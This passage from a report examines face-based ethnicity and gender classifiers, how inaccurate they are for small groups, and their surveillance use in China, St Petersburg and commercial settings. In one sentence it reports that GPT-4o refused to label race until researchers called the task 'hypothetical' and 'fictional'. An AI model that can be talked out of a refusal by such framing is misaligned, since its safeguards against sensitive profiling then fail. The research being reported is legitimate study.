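|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92.8 | 84.2 | 79.9 |
| Black | 81.5 | 87.0 | 90.1 |
| East Asian | 76.4 | 87.3 | 91.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| Indian | 61.1 | 76.1 | 70.4 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6 | 51.1 | 41.6 |
| Latino | 24.7 | 39.1 | 53.5 |
| All faces | 81.5 | 68.4 | 69.3 |

The FairFace classifier has the highest overall accuracy because most of the faces in its test were white. If the seven groups had been the same size, as in the other test, its average accuracy would have been 64%. An overall accuracy for ethnicity therefore means little without knowing the mix of people in the test.

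These figures may also be too favourable, because FairFace leaves out faces that the annotators could not agree on. The two newer models are fairly small, and larger ones may match the annotators' labels more often.

More training data did not help every group. When Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on their full collection instead of 9,000 faces, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 74.2% for Middle Eastern faces but fell from 28.1% to 24.7% for Latino ones. Latin Americans have European, African and Indigenous ancestors in many combinations, so there may be no common appearance to learn.

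*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 10,954 FairFace photographs. GPT-4o at first refused to label race, but complied when the researchers called the task "hypothetical" and "fictional". It labelled 68% of the faces correctly when choosing among seven groups, and 76.4% when the researchers merged the East Asian and Southeast Asian groups, so roughly a quarter of its errors came from confusing the two. The FairFace classifier scored 72% with seven groups, and a smaller Google model that the researchers trained for the task scored 75.7%.

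The wrong labels also vary between models. Atabuzzaman and Thomas compared two versions of the model LaViDa, which process images in the same way but contain different language models. Given tightly cropped faces, one version labelled 63% of Latinos "East Asian". The other version's most common labels for them were "Indian" and "White". If ambiguous faces or careless annotators were the only cause, the two versions should have made similar errors. The label a person gets can therefore depend on which language model the software contains.

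### Why a street camera would do worse

All these tests used photographs, most of which people had taken deliberately and chosen to publish. Surveillance cameras often film from above, in poor light, and record faces only a few dozen pixels wide. Labelling ethnicity probably requires more detail than labelling gender, which Girrbach and colleagues found hard below 30 pixels.

Picture quality seems to matter even among ordinary photographs. The FairFace classifier correctly classified 89% of black faces in news photographs, but only 69.5% of those in tweets. Other things must matter too, because it did much better on Southeast Asian faces in tweets than in news photographs.

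A street camera also offers fewer clues from the surroundings. InternVL2.5 recognised only 19.4% of Southeast Asian faces when Atabuzzaman and Thomas cropped the pictures tightly, compared with 41.6% when they left some background. The background of a holiday snapshot may show what country the person is in, but a surveillance camera records the same background for everyone who walks past. Clothing may still help, but software that relied on it would confuse people who dress alike.

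Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labelled the race and ethnicity of more than half of the people it found in web images as "unclear", often presumably because they were too small, turned away or partly hidden. A cautious classifier on a street would probably often do the same.

Neighbouring peoples are harder to tell apart than the broad groups in these tests. Appearance usually changes gradually from one region to the next, and people marry across ethnic lines, so there are always faces that would be typical of either group. Better cameras would reduce errors caused by blurred pictures, but not those caused by people looking alike.

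### What the Chinese figures leave out

Three figures exist for systems meant to detect Uyghurs. The first comes from a 2017 draft of a Chinese government guideline, which specified an accuracy of just 70%. IPVM, which reported on the draft, could not find a final version. It expected serious errors in practice because Uyghur detection relies on subtle differences between faces, whereas a glasses detector, for example, can look for a definite object in a definite place.

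The second figure is from Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* reports that Hikvision advertised an accuracy of "no less than 90%" on a product page for recognising a person's sex, ethnicity ("such as Uyghurs, Han") and skin colour, as well as glasses, masks, hats and beards. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so a single figure for all of them looks more like an advertised minimum than a test result. Hikvision later said it had removed the function.

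The third is from a guide for programmers by Kingsoft, a Chinese cloud-computing company. According to Healy, it contains a sample face that the software rates as Uyghur with 48.7% confidence. A confidence score for one picture doesn't show how often the software is right. If "Uyghur" and "non-Uyghur" were the only options and their scores added up to 100%, "non-Uyghur" would have scored slightly higher, at 51.3%. But an operator who set the threshold at 40% would still get an alert. Healy also mentions a Chinese police standard that specifies a score from 0 to 100 for membership of an ethnic group, which leaves the choice of threshold to whoever uses the database.

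None of the three figures separates sensitivity from the false positive rate, which matters a lot when a group is small. In a city where 1% of people are Uyghur, a program that labelled everyone "non-Uyghur" would identify no Uyghurs but still be 99% accurate, easily meeting the draft's requirement and Hikvision's promise.

The figures also don't show which pictures the developers used for testing, how many faces they left out as unclear, or who the non-Uyghurs were. A test with only Uyghurs and Han Chinese would be easier than one that included Kazakhs and Uzbeks, who are also Central Asian peoples. Healy describes a Huawei patent application for a system with only two possible results, Han or Uyghur, which would give everyone else one of those labels.

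The figures also don't show where the "correct" labels came from. Chinese identity cards state the holder's official ethnicity, so a developer with access to police records would not need to ask annotators to guess. Testing against those records would be better than most academic tests, but there's no published evidence that anyone has done it.

### A small group on a busy street

Suppose the claim of 90% is true in the most favourable sense, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The system films 100,000 passers-by, 1% of whom belong to the targeted group.

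The system correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 members, and wrongly labels 9,900 of the 99,000 non-members as members. Of its 10,800 alerts, 900 are correct, so the precision is 8.3%. A police officer who responded to every alert would stop 11 non-members for each member.

One way to read the draft guideline is as a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. This would produce 700 correct and 29,700 false alerts, a precision of 2.3%. At a sensitivity of 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alerts to be correct. None of the photograph tests above comes anywhere near this for neighbouring groups.

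Precision depends heavily on the place. Uyghurs make up a little under half of the population of Xinjiang, their home region. If 45% of the passers-by there were Uyghur, the same 90% system would have a precision of 88%. Precision is therefore lowest in cities where few Uyghurs live and where police would have the most difficulty finding them by other means.

The false alerts would also be concentrated on certain people. In two collections with several photographs of each person, Khan and Fu found that classifiers repeatedly disagreed about the same individuals. Someone whose face the software mistakes for a Uyghur's once will probably set off an alert again. Members of peoples who resemble the targeted group would bear most of these errors.

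### Do counts need accurate labels?

Even if a shop or a city only wants to know what share of its visitors belong to a group, wrong labels matter unless the errors cancel out. For a small group they usually don't cancel out, because the system wrongly includes far more non-members than it misses members.

In the first section's street example, which had the same error rates, 5% of the passers-by belonged to the group, but the software labelled 140 of 1,000 people, or 14%, as members. This is almost three times the true share. Filming more people wouldn't correct the estimate, because the error rates would stay the same.

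If the error rates are known, the operator can correct for them. The reported share q is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true share, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true share. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. So the reply is partly right, since a count can be accurate even if many individual labels are wrong.

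However, the correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose the targeted group's true share of visitors is 5% and the manufacturer states a false positive rate of 10%. If the rate at this entrance is actually 6%, the system reports 10.2%, and the formula turns this into 0.25%. If the rate at the entrance is 12%, the formula gives 7.4%. The lighting, the camera angle and the season's clothing could all cause differences of this size. So could the mix of non-members, because a neighbouring people will set off more false positives than others. If more of them visit, the count of the targeted group rises even if its true share stays the same.

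The problem is worse for groups that the software barely recognises. If its sensitivity is only slightly higher than its false positive rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in either rate produces a large error in the result. Leaving out uncertain labels doesn't solve this, because it removes more people from some groups than from others. When Girrbach and colleagues accepted only labels with high scores, the share of people labelled white increased further.

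The operator therefore has to measure the error rates on site, by asking a sample of visitors for their ethnicity and comparing the answers with the software's labels. With 400 visitors, 20 of them members, chance could shift the corrected share by about 3.6 percentage points either way. Simply counting the answers would give the share to within about 2.1 points, without a camera. The camera would be useful only for things the survey didn't cover, such as differences between weekdays, and only if the error rates stayed the same.

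## Which governments have used cameras to pick out ethnic groups?

China and Russia are the clearest cases. Police in several parts of China have ordered systems that label passers-by as Uyghur or not, and St Petersburg has run ethnicity recognition on its street cameras since 2025. The evidence of what Chinese companies offered is much better than the evidence of how the police used it. In Xinjiang, other kinds of data probably led to far more detentions than ethnicity labels based on faces did. Officials in St Petersburg have said what they want the labels for but do not appear to have published any results.

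### What the Chinese police asked for

Chinese ministries and local authorities issue technical standards for surveillance systems. These standards shape the requirements in police tenders, and companies build products that meet them. According to Healy, ethnicity recognition passed from standards to tenders to products in this way.

In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, drafted the guideline for face recognition mentioned in the previous section. The draft's list of "face attributes" included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published the draft, but a similar standard, GA/T 1400.3-2017, came out the same year. It includes requirements to detect "ethnicity" and "skin color" but does not name any ethnic group. At least three other standards have the same or similar requirements: GA/T 1756-2020, DB41/T 1514-2017 and DB4403/T 43-2020.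 (Healy attributes the last of these to Xinjiang, but 4403 is the official code for Shenzhen, a city in the south.) The "T" means that a standard is only recommended, but a supplier of the standards warns companies to treat "recommended" as mandatory.

China officially recognises 56 ethnic groups, but these tenders specifically named Uyghurs. Yulin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, wanted a system that could tell Uyghurs from Han. Suqian, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, wanted to analyse pictures of passers-by for age, gender, glasses and whether they were Uyghurs. A project in Gansu province required software that automatically labelled each face by age, gender and ethnicity, given as "Han and Uyghur". None of these places is in Xinjiang, and Healy describes such tenders as commonplace even outside that region. A tender is stronger evidence than a standard because it shows that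 a particular authority was willing to pay for the function, but it doesn't show that the winning company delivered it or that it worked.

The companies also helped to write police standards. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* found that Uniview, China's third-largest maker of surveillance cameras, had co-written two that call for ethnicity or skin-colour recognition. IPVM first reported six, then corrected the number. Another IPVM report, which Healy lists, names Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest makers, as co-authors of such standards. Any of the three may have worked only on other parts of the text, but they almost certainly knew about the ethnicity requirement.

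### What the companies offered

The table lists company documents that mention recognising Uyghurs. IPVM found most of them on the companies' own websites.

| Company | Document | Kind of evidence | Labels or function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Megvii | Report of January 2018 | Test | "Uyghur alarm" |
| Hikvision | Camera page, online April to November 2019 | Advertisement | Uyghurs, Han; white, yellow or black skin |
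| Dahua | Guides to police software, 2019 and 2020 | Product guide | "Real-time Uyghur warnings" |
| Tiandy | Developer kit of July 2020 | Code | "Yellow", "black", "white", "the Uyghurs" |
| Uniview | Developer kit, reported in 2020 | Code | Uyghurs |
| Alibaba | Guide for programmers, reported in 2020 | Product guide | Uyghur or not |
| Megvii and SenseTime | Two patent filings of 2019 | Patent | Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, unknown |

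The patents are the weakest evidence, since a company may never build what it patents. SenseTime's filing describes a search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard", but this doesn't mean that anyone could buy such a system. A developer kit is somewhat better evidence. It contains the code that lets programmers connect their own software to a company's cameras, so if it reserves a value for "Uyghur", the company has at least planned for its products to send that label. Tiandy's kit lists Uyghurs next to three skin colours, as if they were a fourth race, and the company's website advertised ethnicity detection.

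The report from Huawei and Megvii comes closer to showing a working product. Huawei had marked it confidential, but IPVM found it with a Google search and downloaded it from Huawei's website. Megvii is one of China's largest face-recognition companies, and the two companies were testing whether its software ran properly on Huawei's video platform. The report lists the "Uyghur alarm" among the basic functions of Megvii's system and records that it "passed", so the function existed by January 2018. A compatibility test doesn't show how often the alarm was right, or whether any police force ever switched it on.

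Dahua's guides describe how its Heart of City software can automatically send police a report when a camera labels someone as Uyghur. The guides also mention a "real-time warning for non-local Uighurs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race, alert police*. A face doesn't show where someone lives, so this warning would need a second step, such as matching the face to a residence record. Another category is "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". Dahua's criteria for this are unknown, but Healy cites reports that a full beard, owning knives or going to a mosque can be enough.

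Alibaba's function was mainly for online use, as part of Cloud Shield, a service that checks pictures, videos and text for things like pornography, politics and violence. A website could use it to automatically flag any video showing a Uyghur for review or removal. Healy points out that it could also be used for surveillance.

All of these systems needed labelled faces. Hikvision advertised jobs at a "Xinjiang Research Institute" inside an armed police camp in Urumqi, the region's capital, where staff would mainly label images and videos. Applicants had to be Han. When IPVM asked about this, Hikvision deleted the advertisements, said the jobs were for work with commercial customers and denied that the institute existed. It is unclear whether staff would have labelled Uyghur faces or something else, such as vehicles.

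### Denials and later findings

Hikvision has said more than once that it stopped offering minority recognition. At a conference in China in 2018, it inadvertently showed a feature that detected "ethnic minority" faces, and the *New York Times* later reported that the company had begun phasing it out that year. But the camera page in the table had been online for seven months when IPVM found it in November 2019. Hikvision deleted the page within days of IPVM's questions and declined to comment. In 2020 it admitted that it had offered the function but said it had cancelled it, and in July 2022 it again claimed to have stopped.

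Five months later, Chengmai County on the southern island of Hainan awarded a surveillance contract worth $6 million. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* reports that the 85-page contract specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection in its "Standard Configuration". A correction to the article, which originally implied that Hikvision had won the contract, says that it went to someone else, who was to use Hikvision's products. The contract shows that a local government far from Xinjiang still agreed to pay for Uyghur detection. It doesn't prove that Hikvision was still supplying the function, because the people who wrote the contract may have copied an old product description. Hikvision did not reply to IPVM's questions about the contract.

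In November 2020 an engineer, Serge Bazanski, found a value for Uyghurs in code that Dahua had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Dahua removed the code and told the *South China Morning Post* that it did not sell products with "ethnicity-focused recognition". The guides to its police software, which came to light about three months later, cast doubt on that denial. Dahua could in theory have described a function that it never sold. It did not answer the *Los Angeles Times*, which could not establish whether anyone had used the warnings.

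IPVM published Alibaba's programmers' guide on 16 December 2020 and reported six days later that the company had admitted what it had done. Uniview deleted its developer kit and did not respond to several requests for comment. IPVM also found that Bresee, a face-recognition company with the same owner as Uniview, had explained in a published document that its "ethnicity" label covered Uyghurs, Tibetans and Han. Tibetans appear in hardly any of the other documents.

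Most of this evidence comes from IPVM, which is openly hostile to these companies and has had to correct some details. But the evidence is mainly the companies' own files, and the companies usually deleted them rather than dispute that they were genuine. These deletions also make it hard to tell whether a company whose website no longer mentions Uyghurs has dropped the function or just stopped advertising it.

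### What an alert set in motion

The best-known evidence of actual use is a *New York Times* investigation from April 2019. In the passages Healy quotes, Chinese authorities use a system to pick out only Uyghurs by their appearance and record their comings and goings for later searches. The headline refers to 500,000 face scans in one month.

Police would find it hard to act on that many scans in real time. In a city with few Uyghurs, even a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 170 false alerts a day. The police may have set a high threshold for alerts, ignored most of them or used the labels mainly to search old recordings. How officers responded to alerts is much less well documented than the software.

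There is more evidence about surveillance in Xinjiang as a whole, where the authorities began a crackdown in late 2016 and sent around a million people to camps and prisons. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, describes how the police chose many of these people. It draws on internal documents, a leaked copy of the software, and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers.

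Xinjiang set out to combine data from banks, railways, phone companies and other sources in one police database. Software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) used this database to compile a file on each person and add tags such as "went on pilgrimage", "studied abroad" or "goes out at night". Administrators questioned people, calculated their risk scores and decided whom to detain. The scores often started at 100, and people lost points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. In one week of 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them.

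One witness, the teacher Kalbinur Sidik, watched a local official click a button labelled "Push Alert". A list of names filled the screen, and the official explained that the police would detain and interrogate these people. The alert therefore listed individuals on whom the state already had a file, whereas a Uyghur alarm on a street camera picks out strangers by their appearance.

Cameras with face recognition supplied data to the IJOP, as did devices that record the identifiers of nearby phones, so the police could link a phone to a face. Once the system had flagged someone, it alerted the police when that person did anything else it classified as suspicious, such as going out at night. An ethnicity label could in principle have been added to this data or used to narrow a search.

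### Why face labels explain only part of the repression

Police in Xinjiang could find out who was Uyghur without a camera. Identity cards state a person's ethnicity, and the authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers to go door to door collecting names, addresses, fingerprints and face scans. The risk score treated people worse because of their ethnicity by taking off points for being Uyghur, but it could easily have used these records instead of an ethnicity classifier.

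Many of the reasons for detention were unrelated to faces. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, was on the IJOP's lists because she had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. She is an ethnic Kazakh, so a perfect classifier would not have labelled her Uyghur. Officials also had quotas for arrests, according to Sidik and five other former officers and administrators. If the software had flagged fewer people, officials might have found others to arrest.

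Cameras can also single out a group by where they are installed. Hikvision won a $46 million contract in Moyu County, Xinjiang, that required face-recognition cameras at the entrances of all 967 mosques. Everyone who enters is likely to be Muslim, so the software only has to identify them.

Errors made matters worse, but most were errors in identifying people or processing data. A former police officer in Xinjiang compared the cameras' results with people's identity cards and found that the cameras often misidentified them. Emails from Landasoft, the Chinese company behind the IJOP software, show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could go free. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officers nevertheless heard that "computers cannot lie".

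Ethnicity recognition probably helped the police more outside Xinjiang, in places where Uyghurs are rare and the local police may know little about them. This fits the tenders in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu, the Hainan contract and Dahua's warning for "non-local" Uyghurs. IPVM has also reported that the authorities use Hikvision's technology to track Uyghurs in 12 provinces outside Xinjiang. Most alerts in these places would be false, as the previous section explained.

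The Xinjiang government told the AP that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime, respects legal rights and does not target any ethnicity. The last claim is hard to reconcile with a scoring system that deducts points from people for being Uyghur.

### American suppliers

Kang found that American companies supplied much of the equipment and software used in Chinese surveillance, drawing on tens of thousands of leaked emails and confidential documents, thousands of government purchasing records, and interviews with more than 100 people.

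The clearest link to ethnicity recognition is a 2019 advertisement that Dell and a Chinese surveillance company ran on Dell's official account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. It promoted a "military-grade" laptop with "all-race recognition", but doesn't make clear whether this meant labelling people's race or recognising individuals of every race. Dell told the AP that it follows export rules.

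Other companies supplied general-purpose parts, such as the chips needed both to classify faces and to count cars. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to cameras, including ones in Xinjiang and Tibet, until the United States imposed sanctions. IPVM reported in 2019 that some Chinese projects with Uyghur recognition required Intel and Nvidia hardware. Intel condemned this. When the Hainan contract became public, Nvidia said it could not control the "downstream sale of its products".

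The IJOP software also drew on American technology. IBM had licensed Landasoft to sell i2, a program for analysing police data, and Landasoft later copied it to make its own product. IBM says that it ended the relationship in 2014, has banned sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of i2 being sold to the police in Xinjiang, though the leaked emails suggest that it was. The region's systems also used servers and databases from Oracle and Microsoft. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it had knowingly sold technology to the military or police as part of updates to a national policing system, and Oracle did not comment on the record.

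These findings show that American technology helped the police to track and detain Uyghurs. They give little evidence of how many suppliers knew about ethnicity recognition in particular, or whether the police could have built it without those suppliers. The flow of American products slowed after 2019, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of them.

### St Petersburg

Russian companies were offering ethnicity recognition several years before a Russian city announced plans to use it. IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* found the function at four companies in 2021. Neither IPVM nor Reuters, which investigated at the same time, could confirm that the police used it. NtechLab, which supplies Moscow's face-recognition system, said it had never delivered the function to a customer, and VisionLabs said it had not sold a single licence. AxxonSoft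 said it had accidentally integrated the function from other companies' software and had removed it. Tevian said it did not know which of its partners used it.

In February 2025 Oleg Kapitanov, who heads St Petersburg's committee on relations between ethnic groups, announced that the city would add ethnicity recognition software to about 8,000 of its 102,000 cameras. The licence cost 38.4 million roubles (about $434,000), according to The Moscow Times' *St. Petersburg to Introduce Ethnicity Recognition Software in CCTV Cameras* (2025). That is 4,800 roubles, or $54, per camera.

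Six months later, far more cameras had the function. Igor Nikonov, the deputy head of the city's IT committee, said at a budget hearing that about 50,000 did. Nikonov spoke of six types of "races and nationalities" and listed five: Europeans, people of African descent, and people from the Caucasus, Central Asia and East Asia. The sixth is probably South Asians, whom earlier reports mentioned. The Insider's *St. Petersburg rolls out cameras allegedly capable of recognizing the “ethnic affiliation” of passersby* names Hitech-Integratsiya as the winner of the licence contract, but it is unclear who developed the classifier.

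Officials have given several reasons for the system. Kapitanov first said that it would help prevent "ethnic enclaves" and social tension. The city also wanted to predict how many police it would need at large events, and where to send officers and volunteers who speak other languages. *Cameras in St. Petersburg Learn to Recognize Up to Six Types* (www1.ru, 2025) reports that Kapitanov called the system a statistical tool. The use Nikonov described in August sounded more like policing. He said that the system shows where certain groups concentrate, and that law enforcement agencies then make decisions. He said it also helps find "rubber apartments", overcrowded homes that migrants often use as a registered address.

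### What the city can learn from the labels

The six categories don't fit these purposes well, because they describe how people look and the officials are mainly interested in migrants. About 20% of people in Russia are not ethnic Russians, so a citizen from Chechnya may get the same label as a migrant from Azerbaijan. AxxonSoft told IPVM in 2021 that its software could not tell migrants from Central Asia apart from local citizens. The labels would not help much with languages either. People from Tajikistan and Uzbekistan would both count as Central Asian, but Tajik is related to Persian and Uzbek to Turkish.

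Comparing districts is also difficult. Suppose that 3% of the passers-by in one district and 6% in another are Central Asian, and that the software has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. It would report 11.8% in the first district and 13.6% in the second. The true share is twice as high in the second district, but the reported share is only about 15% higher. If worse lighting raised the false positive rate in the first district to 12%, the software would report 13.7% there, and the two districts would look almost the same. The city has not said how accurate its software is, so outsiders cannot correct for these errors.

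A street camera might still detect a large change in one place, such as several hundred people gathering for a religious festival. It might also help the police find a building that many Central Asians enter, though this could be a hostel, a mosque or a popular restaurant. They would then have to check the people inside, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

Some of the first critics were close to the state. Valery Fadeyev, the chairman of the president's Human Rights Council, called the plan "degrading to human dignity". He also noted that Russian passports no longer state ethnicity, as Meduza's *Officials in St. Petersburg are about to equip surveillance cameras* reports. Konstantin Zatulin, a member of parliament who thinks the police should know the ethnicity of offenders, doubted that a recording could establish it. Alexandra Dokuchayeva, of a state-affiliated institute that studies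 the former Soviet countries, expected the cameras to increase ethnic tension. An expert at ADC Memorial (2025), a group that campaigns against discrimination, called the plan ethnic profiling aimed at migrants.

Hostility to migrants grew after the 2024 attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, which the authorities blamed on citizens of Tajikistan. The police have since raided migrants' homes and workplaces, and in some cases people have had to register for military service. If officers already suspect a group, they can use a map of where its members gather to decide where to go next, even if the system never identifies individuals.

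Nikonov promised figures on solved crimes for the end of 2025. The city does not seem to have published them, or any count of people stopped because of the labels. Fontanka's *Петербургу понадобится ещё 7 лет, чтобы камеры смогли охватить весь город* (2026) reports that the city's camera network will grow to 118,000 cameras by the end of 2026 and will need another seven years to cover the whole city.

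Even if the figures appear, a rise in solved crimes wouldn't show that ethnicity recognition caused it. The city also uses cameras to identify people, and more patrols in a district will usually find more offences there. A better test would compare similar districts with and without ethnicity recognition and count how many innocent people the police stopped in each.

As in Xinjiang, face matching probably affects individual migrants more than ethnicity labels. In 2021 Tevian argued that a police force that wanted to profile minorities would not bother with ethnic classification, because it would have everyone's photograph and could use face recognition instead. Russia now collects photographs and fingerprints from foreigners at the border. According to Memorial, police in the Moscow metro apparently used the face-recognition system Sfera in a mass detention of foreigners suspected of breaking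 immigration rules. Since January 2025 Moscow has also required all construction sites, where many migrants work, to have cameras connected to the city's central system.

But the police can still use ethnicity labels to work out where to look for people who are not on any list. The Russian government also plans to combine video from regional networks in one federal system, which would make it easier to run an ethnicity classifier on cameras in other cities. Memorial thinks other regions probably already have projects aimed at migrants.

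### Sales to other countries

Dahua included a race filter in software for ordinary customers as well as the police. Its SmartPSS program let some users search existing video by race, age, gender, masks or beards, and focus future recordings on people who matched. Dahua's public developer kit had values for "yellow", "black" and "white" people. Daniel Lewkovitz, who runs an Australian security company, found the filter in SmartPSS while reviewing recordings to help the police with a criminal case. He was appalled and decided to stop working with Dahua.

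This case shows that the function had reached a customer outside China, but not that a government used it. The Los Angeles Times counted 80 public contracts for Dahua equipment in California alone, including one for cameras on school buses, but could not find out whether any products sold in the United States had the filter. A customer may also have the function without knowing it, as Lewkovitz did until he opened the menu. The number of cameras sold is therefore a poor measure of how many people they sort by race.

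Other Chinese companies have advertised similar functions abroad. The Moscow Times cites a December 2022 *Guardian* report about a Chinese security company promoting ethnicity recognition while it faced a ban in Britain. China also sells surveillance technology to Iran and Russia, according to Kang, though not necessarily with ethnicity recognition.

Russian suppliers have foreign customers too. VisionLabs makes 80% of its sales in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. It told IPVM that it had developed its race classifier to check whether its face matching worked equally well for everyone, and that most face-recognition products contain something similar. Such checks are a legitimate use, and researchers run them too. But a company can run one on its own test pictures, so it doesn't need to give customers the classifier.

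## Where have cameras sorted people by gender, and with what result?

Shopping centres, a metro operator and a women-only app have all used automatic gender recognition on their customers. In Canada and Brazil, the authorities objected that the operators had recorded people's faces without consent, an objection that applied whether or not the software labelled their gender correctly. In Australia, the software admitted a transgender woman to the app, but the app's founder later removed her, and the courts ruled that the company had discriminated against her by doing so. Iran uses cameras to help enforce its compulsory headscarf rules, but the authorities must identify a woman before they can punish her.

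### How a screen estimates who is watching

An advertising screen or information kiosk with a camera labels a viewer's gender as described earlier. The software usually also estimates age, either by choosing one age band or by averaging the bands, weighted by confidence score. If the scores are 0.5 for 20 to 29, 0.3 for 30 to 39 and 0.2 for 40 to 49, the weighted average of the bands' midpoints is about 32 years.

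The software can also measure how long someone stays and whether they look at the screen. The operator may just compile statistics from the results, for example to tell an advertiser that 60% of the people who looked at its poster on Tuesday were women. Or the screen may immediately show one advertisement to women and another to men.

When an advertising screen gets someone's gender wrong, it usually does little harm. For example, a man with long hair may see an advertisement for tights. Correct labels could do more harm, for instance if a screen advertised well-paid jobs only to men. In the Canadian and Brazilian cases, however, the operators said they only wanted statistics, and the disputes were about the recording itself.

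### Shopping-centre maps in Canada

Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest owners of shopping centres, installed touch-screen maps with cameras behind the glass at the edge of the screen, where they were hard to notice. A supplier called Mappedin ran the software. After a test in 2017, Cadillac Fairview used it in 12 shopping centres in five provinces from 31 May to 31 July 2018, on roughly 60% of the maps.

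The Cadillac Fairview system came to light because one of the screens in Calgary displayed some of its code, including the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer", and a visitor posted a photograph of it on Reddit. The federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta and British Columbia then investigated. Their report, *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020), describes how the system briefly stored a picture of each face in the camera's view, converted it into a list of numbers, and used those numbers to estimate gender and age range. Mappedin analysed the results and gave Cadillac Fairview summaries of visitor traffic and of how people used the maps.

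Cadillac Fairview argued that it had collected no personal information, because it never tried to identify anyone and kept only the anonymous estimates. But the investigators found about 5 million of the lists of numbers on a server that was no longer in use. Mappedin had stored them on Cadillac Fairview's behalf, for no apparent purpose. They also found about 16 hours of video from tests at two shopping centres, some of it with sound.

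Some accounts described the 5 million lists as 5 million people. The Alberta commissioner's press release was titled *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* (OIPC Alberta), and Warburton (2020) reported for Reuters that the company had collected the personal information of 5 million people. The investigation report doesn't give the number of people. Someone who used the maps on ten visits could have produced ten or more lists, so the true number was probably well below 5 million.

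The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had used the lists to identify shoppers, but they still classed the lists as sensitive biometric information because such a list can identify a person. It can also be used later to label people by ethnicity, without the original pictures.

The investigators concluded that Cadillac Fairview should have asked each person for express consent before analysing their face. The company had relied on stickers at the entrances telling visitors they could get its privacy policy from guest services. The relevant passage was in the middle of the 5,000-word policy. When the investigators asked an employee at one shopping centre for the policy, the request caused confusion.

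The commissioners imposed no fine. Cadillac Fairview had switched the system off in July 2018, after the first press reports, and later deleted the lists and recordings, except for what it had to keep for legal reasons. It continued to dispute the findings and refused to promise to ask for express consent if it used the technology again.

The harm in this case came from recording shoppers without their consent. The recording would have broken the same rules even if the software had labelled every shopper correctly, and the report does not describe anyone being treated worse because of a label. Storing the lists made the intrusion worse and was unnecessary, since a system can delete each list as soon as it has estimated the person's gender and age.

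### Advertising screens on the São Paulo metro

In 2018, ViaQuatro, the private operator of Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed advertising screens with cameras at seven stations and called them "digital interactive doors". The software came from the American company AdMobilize, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. ViaQuatro told a Brazilian court that the system counted people and recorded their gender, age group and emotions, how far away they were, and how long they stayed and paid attention.

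The consumer organisation Idec sued ViaQuatro in 2018, asking for at least 100 million reais in damages. A judge ordered the company to switch the cameras off within 48 hours or pay 50,000 reais a day, and later ordered it to cover them with stickers. A civil court under the State of São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021) issued the final first-instance judgment in May 2021.

ViaQuatro's defence was much the same as Cadillac Fairview's. It said the cameras detected faces without recognising anyone, and the system stored no images and produced only statistics. The judge, Patrícia Martins Conceição, held that ViaQuatro had to prove this and had failed to. It had not asked for an expert examination of the equipment in the stations. Instead it offered a report from a case that three individuals had brought against it and lost. The expert in that case had examined identical equipment, but not the screens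 in the stations.

The ruling did not depend on this gap in the evidence. Even if the system identified nobody, Conceição wrote, ViaQuatro had collected passengers' images for commercial purposes without their knowledge or consent. Merely detecting a face seemed to her to fall under the legal concept of biometric data. She accepted that a metro operator may film passengers for their safety, but distinguished this from filming them to study their reactions to advertisements. She also noted that the passengers included children, who have special protection under Brazilian law.

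The court prohibited ViaQuatro from collecting images, sounds or other personal data with this equipment without passengers' prior consent. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022) summarises the decision as requiring consent for any face recognition or face detection software. This would cover a screen that only counts the faces in front of it.

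Conceição set the damages at 100,000 reais, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for, partly because there was no proof that ViaQuatro had permanently stored, shared or published the images. In May 2023 the appeal court raised the sum to 500,000 reais, or about $100,000, as Idec (2023) reported. The money was to go to a public fund, not to the passengers. ViaQuatro could still appeal at that point.

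Nobody knows how many people the cameras recorded, and the judgment refers only to an "incalculable number" who pass through the stations every day. As in Canada, the harm was recording without consent, and the ruling did not depend on whether the labels were accurate. Passengers also had less choice than the Canadian shoppers, because a commuter has to wait on the platform while a shopper can avoid a touch-screen map. Idec's lawyer called the practice "a kind of forced market research".

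### The selfie check at Giggle

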